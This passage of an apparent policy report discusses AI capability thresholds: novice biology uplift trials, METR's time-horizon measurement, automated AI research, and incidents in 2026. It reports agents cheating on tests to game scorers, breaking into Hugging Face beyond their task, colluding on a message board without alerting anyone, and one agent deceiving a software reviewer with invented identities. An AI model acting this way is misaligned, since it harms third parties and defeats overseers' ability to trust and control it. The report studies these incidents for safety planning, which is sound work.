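For novices, researchers have tested the effect of AI directly instead of relying on expert opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone through a series of tasks that stood in for work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

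The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed it. With so few successes, a difference of one person is almost no evidence that either group had an advantage.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. In a separate survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a fairly large benefit from AI. But the forecasts also badly overestimated how many people would succeed, which is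 a good reason for governments not to rely on expert guesses when an experiment is possible.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that a novice with AI would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice using only the internet. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20 of every 100 novices would complete a task using only the internet, the best estimate is that about 28 would complete it with AI, but the number could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52.

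The interval therefore includes a modest harm, no effect and a substantial benefit, though the statistical model gave an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial had begun to look uninformative on its main measure, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. However, the intermediate steps also suggest a benefit, since a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 tracked. The upper end of the interval may be the most useful number for planners, because it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have tripled novices' success at this kind of task.

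A study of similar models in the same month gave a much larger figure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices did not always ask good questions or recognize good answers.

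| Definition or study | Who gets help | Compared with | Task | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | No baseline in the wording | Making or obtaining and deploying a weapon | "Significantly" |
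| Hong and colleagues | People with little laboratory experience | The internet without AI | Laboratory work | About 1.4 times, uncertain |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biology | The internet without AI | Problems at a computer | About 4.2 times |

The two studies used similar people, similar models and the same comparison, so most of the difference probably comes from the task. A company that tested its model only at a computer could accurately report that it made novices four times as good at biology, while a company that ran a laboratory trial could accurately report no significant effect. The companies' thresholds concern weapons, which have to be made in a laboratory, so Hong's trial is closer to what they describe. It still differs considerably from making a weapon, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to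 buy materials, avoid suspicion or combine their work into a single project.

### Opposite readings of the same result

The trial cannot show what later models would do. GPT-5 became available to participants only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results came out in February 2026, after companies had released better models. OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent three weeks after the trial began and could not have waited for the results. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, so a determined attacker might use the same tools better.

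Some readers nevertheless took the result as confirmation that AI cannot replace tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 gave poor advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations by reviewing participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit that also contributed to Zhang's study.

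They looked at one task that began with a planning decision participants could make entirely at a computer. According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as making the decision correctly, which put the success rate at 21 percent and made hands-on work seem like the main obstacle. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

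This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge explains the whole result, but it does not show how much better novices would do with a 2026 model. The people who found a workable plan may also have been the most careful in the laboratory, in which case the others would have done worse than 41 percent even with good advice. More than half of those with the right plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the quality of the newer models' advice, but Zhang's novices did not always make good use of advice that was already available.

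In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a poor defense in any case. They think the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence that these are attainable, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022.

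Unlike most of those graduates, however, Hong's novices had no teachers. The trial supports Jia and colleagues on single skills, since 55 percent of the internet group completed one basic task that experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. It supports them much less on longer projects, since more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete three tasks in eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that demonstrations can convey some things that text cannot.

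Other experts see a more immediate risk from organizations that already have laboratories and trained staff than from novices, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian news report based on one in The Guardian. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the expertise these organizations have rather than removing the need for it. Digi24 also reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so Anthropic could not judge the danger from the science alone. Even a large trial with undergraduates would reveal little about users like these.

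A trial with current models would settle part of the disagreement about novices. People using a 2026 model should do clearly better than Hong's participants if bad advice was the main obstacle, and about as badly if it was tacit knowledge. Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet. Britain may be able to run one, since it has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon, and it is unclear how much of the money will go to trials.

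### Whether experiments could make AGI less vague

Biological uplift is a vaguer threshold than it first appears, but experiments can make it less vague. Before Hong's trial, people could reasonably believe that mid-2025 models made laboratory novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial made that belief hard to defend, and a larger one would further narrow the range of plausible effects.

No experiment can say how much uplift is too much, but the results can help an official decide. Let *n* be the number of people who try to make a weapon over some period, *p* the chance that each would succeed without AI, and *r* the uplift. The expected number of additional successes is

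additional successes = *n* × *p* × (*r* − 1)

Suppose that without AI, 20 people would try over ten years, each with a 5 percent chance of success, so that one would be expected to succeed. An uplift of 1.42 would add about 0.4 successes, and an uplift of 2.62 would add about 1.6. The numbers for *n* and *p* are invented, and AI might also increase *n* by encouraging more people to try. The formula also assumes that uplift on a laboratory task carries over to a whole weapon. Still, an official who thought even 0.4 additional attacks intolerable could set the threshold well below 1.4 and give a reason that others could examine.

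Researchers could do something similar for AGI if they chose one definition. To test for "Competent AGI" as Morris and colleagues define it, they could give a list of tasks to a sample of skilled adults and to a model, then count the tasks on which the model did at least as well as the median adult. That would reduce the uncertainty about whether the model met this definition. But it would not persuade someone who thought the list had the wrong tasks, and nothing outside the definition would show who was right.

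People who disagree about how to measure uplift can settle the argument because they all want to know how likely someone is to make a weapon. Hong's laboratory trial should therefore count for more than Zhang's computer tasks when a planner estimates what a novice could produce. There is no similar outcome for deciding whether hearing should count for as much as mathematics in a definition of AGI. Someone could supply one, for instance by defining AGI as a system that would put half of office workers out of a job, and economists could then study how close a model came. But the government would then be planning for mass unemployment, and it could use the economists' results without the word AGI.

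OpenAI's framework reflects this difference. It opens with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, but AGI is not one of its thresholds. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it has a plausible path to severe harm and there is a test whose results closely follow the potential for that harm. Helping a novice make a known weapon has such a path, and Hong's trial provides the beginnings of such a test.

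## Autonomous agents and the incidents of 2026

Autonomous operation is the least specific of the abilities that critics of the AGI concept usually want planners to track. An agent is a copy of a model running with tools it can use to act, and it could work alone for a week on tax software or on a cyberattack. Evaluators therefore tend to measure how much an agent can do without help on any kind of task. In June 2026, this measurement produced no usable result for an OpenAI model. Weeks later, copies of that model and of another model broke into a company's systems during a test.

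### Three time horizons for one model

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how consistently the model finishes each one. METR then fits a curve like the one behind Epoch's index:

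success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. If *β* is 0.7, a model succeeds on 67 percent of tasks half as long as its horizon and 33 percent of tasks twice as long. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon measures human working time and does not show how long the model can run.

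METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also published results under two other scoring rules.

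| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80 percent if it counts as success. With *β* at 0.7, the corresponding horizons are about 11, 32 and 63 hours. Discarding Sol's cheating also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

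METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A planner with a fixed threshold could not have turned to other evidence in this way. If an agency had set the Federation of American Scientists' signpost for long autonomous operation at 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would have been below it under METR's normal rule and above it under the other two.

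Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much legitimate programming a model can do. Someone worried about loss of control has more reason to care about the cheating, but the 270-hour figure would mislead them too, since a model may need only minutes to find the answer to a very long task. The rate of cheating would be more useful to them than any of the horizons, because it measures disposition and the horizons are meant to measure capability.

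METR concentrated on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because a company that noticed cheating and concealment would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR published this assessment on June 26, the same day that agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations took administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI discovered this nine days later.

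### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the attack back to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was supposed to provide them with software. Some had tasks that they could not complete without a missing file, so they asked whether another agent had it. The main events followed over the summer:

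- June 27: An alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the server as a message board during a cyber evaluation. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- July 4 to 6: The server failed under heavy use by agents. OpenAI found that they had taken it over, and replaced it.
- July 7 and 8: OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents set up a new message board and reached the public internet.
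- July 10: An agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board.
- July 11 to 13: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands there and downloaded private code and data. Hugging Face then locked them out.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an attack.
- July 20 and 21: OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face and made the incident public.

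Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed records of about 1,300 agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, more than 90 percent took part. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended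 to release, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden route, so they looked for a way to fool it.

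Investigators inferred this motive from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to classify these motives, and did not have time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. Keeping answers off the internet might have prevented the attack if the agents wanted solutions, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, telling them how it worked might have been enough. OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' records, so they could have received full marks for the answers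 they already had before they attacked anyone.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it.

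### Live-internet tests in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

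AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI still called the attempt on the software project its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

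Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to go beyond its task, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other materials, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. A single unusual run could therefore have contributed to the actions counted in several others.

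AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led an agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### Disposition, numbers and test conditions

OpenAI and AISI were both testing how well models could attack computer networks. The results could help them decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High or Critical level for cyber offense. These thresholds describe what a model can do when someone gives it a target, but nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face or deceive a software reviewer. The tests also created part of the danger, because the evaluators had switched off safeguards and given the models attacks to carry out.

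Capability was necessary, because a model that could not break into a network would have done little harm, however persistent it was. But the same model can behave very differently under different conditions. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products than with the simpler instructions it uses for research. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the research model that led the attack and found that the model had cheated and probed off-limits systems more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behavior.

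Even a very rare disposition can matter if a company runs enough agents. If each agent has a probability *p* of starting something harmful, and *N* agents act independently, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 for each agent, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1 percent with 100 agents and about 86 percent with 20,000. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents.

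When agents can communicate, each can use what the others discover. As an invented example, suppose an attack has four steps, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of working out any given step. A lone agent would work out all four about once in a hundred million attempts. With 500 isolated agents, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1 in 200,000. If the 500 share every discovery, the chance that they collectively work out all four steps is about 97 percent. Real agents also copy one another's mistakes, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group they studied reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents contributed by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

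The message board also served as memory. The agent that started it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more computing time. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. A shared written record can partly make up for the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in OpenAI's models, so a profile of one model's abilities may understate what a group of copies can do.

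Test conditions also mattered. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. The British incident makes that harder to accept, since it happened within weeks of the attack, at a different organization, and mostly involved another company's model. But both incidents involved very difficult tasks, disabled safeguards and agents that used one another's work. That combination may be rare among ordinary customers but fairly common in tests of dangerous capabilities.

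### Whether planning for AGI would have helped

A planner who tracked only cyber offense and biological uplift would have had no obvious reason to prepare for either incident. RAND's list of problems was better in this respect. Mitre included artificial entities with agency in his testimony to senators in March 2025, sixteen months before the attack. An official who took that seriously might have asked who would respond if one company's agents attacked another company, and who would have authority to shut them down. RAND's Day After AGI exercises would have been a good place to ask.

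None of these systems had to be AGI, though, and METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models. A government that waited for AGI before acting on RAND's warning would still have been waiting in July. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, do not recommend waiting. They call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and expect increasingly advanced AI to change economies and militaries whether or not companies cross it soon. Their warning was useful because it described a kind of behavior, so an official could have acted on it without using the term AGI.

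Associating this behavior with AGI might also have led planners to look for the wrong signs. RAND was concerned about systems with their own aims, but the agents at OpenAI were trying to get a good score on a test. The June messages were largely ordinary cheating, and an analyst looking for a machine that sought power or tried to escape its creators could have dismissed them as such.

Definitions of AGI usually do not specify whether a group of agents counts as one system. If it does, a company might cross the AGI threshold by running more copies of a model it has already tested. If it does not, a group could do things that no single agent could do, and the definition would not cover the group.

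### Adding disposition and coordination to the list

Advocates of capability-specific planning can reply that their list was too short and that they can add disposition and coordination to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further under other conditions, and whether particular training runs caused the behavior. The August investigation covered deception and collaboration, but not training or whether the agents would have gone further.

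The most direct measure of disposition is the share of runs in which a model goes beyond its task. OpenAI's new test measures roughly this. The result can change by a factor of 100 depending on the instructions and software, so a threshold would have to specify both, just as a threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness. A government would also want results from tests run under the conditions companies use internally, since neither incident took place in a released product.

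Detecting rare behavior takes many test runs. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The five other models in the British test took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, but that result is consistent with a misbehavior rate of nearly 7 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. A company that plans to run tens of thousands of agents would therefore need a properly contained test of about the same size.

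Good behavior in a test is also weaker evidence than a successful attack. A model that takes over a simulated network is clearly capable of doing so, but one that stays within its task may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and warned that METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misbehavior is therefore a poor reason to relax controls, although a high rate is still a good reason to restrict a model.

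Coordination may be easier to measure, because researchers could borrow the method they use for biological uplift. They could give the same task and total computing time to 100 agents that can communicate and 100 that cannot, and compare how far each group gets. The incident at OpenAI had no such comparison group, so the conclusion that lone agents would have fallen short is an informed judgment. An experiment could measure how much difference communication makes and whether that difference grows with group size.

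Test conditions require rules about how developers and governments run tests. They do not belong on a list of a model's abilities because they are not a property of the model. AISI has decided to check that its tasks are solvable, monitor agents as they work and require a specific reason for giving them internet access.

A measurement also has to lead to a decision. On June 27, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but they let the evaluation continue. On July 28, AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic, although their agents had already been acting outside the test for up to three days. AISI had the advantage of knowing what had happened at OpenAI. But a rule to stop any test in which supposedly isolated agents contact one another would have been easy to write before either incident, and OpenAI could have applied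 it two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

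## Automated AI research and its effect on other capabilities

Planners can add dangerous abilities to a list as they learn about them, and give each its own test and response. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build new AI systems, is harder to handle this way because it could speed up progress in every other ability on the list, even though it harms nobody directly.

An invented example shows how separate thresholds might then fail. Suppose cyber offense, persuasion and biological uplift all stand at 50 on some scale and become dangerous at 60, 70 and 90. An agency starts preparing for each danger only after the ability crosses its threshold, takes a year to prepare, and can work on only one danger at a time. If every ability rises by 10 points a year, they cross their thresholds after one, two and four years, and the agency is ready a year late each time. Now suppose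 AI speeds up AI research, so that every ability rises by 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. They then cross their thresholds after 12, 18 and 27 months, and the agency is ready 12 months late for cyber offense, 18 for persuasion and 21 for biological uplift.

For automated AI research to lead to broadly capable AI, AI has to speed up AI research considerably, and the resulting progress has to reach other abilities at roughly the same time. There is better evidence that AI can speed up the research than that the progress would spread this way.

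### How the feedback loop works

Nine economists set out the mechanism in a series of models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop with three steps:

1. Researchers find a better training method, so a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.
2. With the same computing power as before, the developer can now train a more capable model.
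3. The more capable model does more of the research, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Each discovery also affects how hard the next one is to make. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required more and more research effort. The loop can sustain itself only if it overcomes this tendency.

Its strength is the product of three quantities:

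loop strength = *r* × *s* × *k*

Here *r* is the eventual percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1 percent rise in research effort, *s* is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 percent rise in AI capability, and *k* is the percentage rise in capability from a 1 percent rise in efficiency. If the product of the three is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is below 1, progress slows down unless something outside the loop keeps growing.

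A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself can still greatly increase the effect of an initial improvement. At a strength of 0.5, a 1 percent improvement leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent, or double the original improvement. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be ten times the original. Planners who wait for proof of a self-sustaining loop could therefore miss a very large acceleration.

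The strength can also fall as research runs into bottlenecks. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's computing power by 90 percent reduces the total by 45 percent, but even cutting it to zero reduces the total by only 50 percent. Any further reduction has to come from the other stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Other possible bottlenecks include data and the computing power for experiments. Developers can buy more of both if better models bring in more revenue, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that larger economic loop to work more slowly.

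### Whether the loop is strong enough

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop is still far too weak to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calibration the same month that supports his view of the loop's current strength but is less reassuring about the future.

The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year, which suggests that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. The feedback loop between AI capability and research effort therefore sustains itself if 4.5 more points are enough to double research effort again, which means each point must raise effort by about 15 percent, continuously compounded.

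The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or 48 percent for every 4.5 points, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength may have been lower.

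The answer reverses if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which is one of the estimates they list. If everything else stayed the same, 4.5 more points would then have to raise research effort by only 39 percent, and the reported gain would be more than enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

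The calibration also averages over a period in which the effect was probably growing. In a July note about the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its authors say the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. Even if Naam is right that the loop was weak in September, an official could be wrong to plan on it staying that weak for two years.

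### What the companies report

AI companies have the best data on their own research, and they have published several measures of how much of that research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. No area had reached AL5.

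Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from internal records, including Slack messages. The company therefore rated its own work using its own records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. Outside checks would make the figure more trustworthy, but the index would still measure Claude's share of the work, not the effect of that work on progress. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the tasks while people struggle with the rest, new models might arrive hardly any sooner.

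Anthropic's other test is whether AI has produced a sustained twofold acceleration in research, which is more useful to a planner because it concerns pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still judged the test unmet in September.

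OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and an AI system had judged which tasks succeeded. OpenAI can truthfully say it reached the goal, but another company with the same system might say it had not.

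Some of the most striking figures measure only activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That fits the prediction if an agent counts as a worker, but many may have been doing minor parts of the same job.

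It is hard to guess which way the companies' interests would bias these numbers. Rapid automation may impress investors, but it also supports calls for regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

### Two research projects without human direction

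Researchers outside the companies have tested whether an agent can manage a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is working with data unlike its training data. The papers were not public, so the agent could not look up the answers. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers.

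They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired computing problems and run hundreds of experiments without help, which most of the study's co-authors had not expected. But the agents made poor research decisions. In one project the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

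The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two projects are also a very small sample. Co-authors Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner, who helped run the test, are among the best-known critics of the AGI milestone. Their views could have influenced their choices, though they published the reviews for others to judge.

A more basic limitation is that AI companies may not need this kind of research for much of their progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on answering open-ended questions and how much on improving scores on well-defined tasks, where agents already beat human experts in some cases. If most progress comes from well-defined tasks, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal, especially if people choose the tasks.

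### An outside estimate of the acceleration

That seems to be happening at Anthropic. On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week assessment based on staff interviews, confidential research and data from unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

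METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, and that most of the speedup came from people using AI as an assistant. These findings are consistent with the rejected papers. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line for sabotage and Anthropic's AL5 both require full autonomy, so AI would not have crossed either one even though the pace nearly doubled.

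| Measure | Who defines it | Who checks it | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, on Epoch AI's scale | Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% (August) |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not met (September) |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI | OpenAI | Reached (September) |
| Unpublished research questions | Kirgis and colleagues | The researchers who wrote the original papers | Both papers rejected |
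| Pace of progress at Anthropic | METR | METR, with confidential access | 1.9 times the earlier pace (November) |

A threshold based on pace has its own problems. METR's interval includes values above and below 2, so an official could not tell from it whether the pace of progress had doubled. An agreement that triggered some action at a twofold acceleration would also have to specify whether the comparison was with last year's pace or with the pace without AI. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's added help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and that help made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

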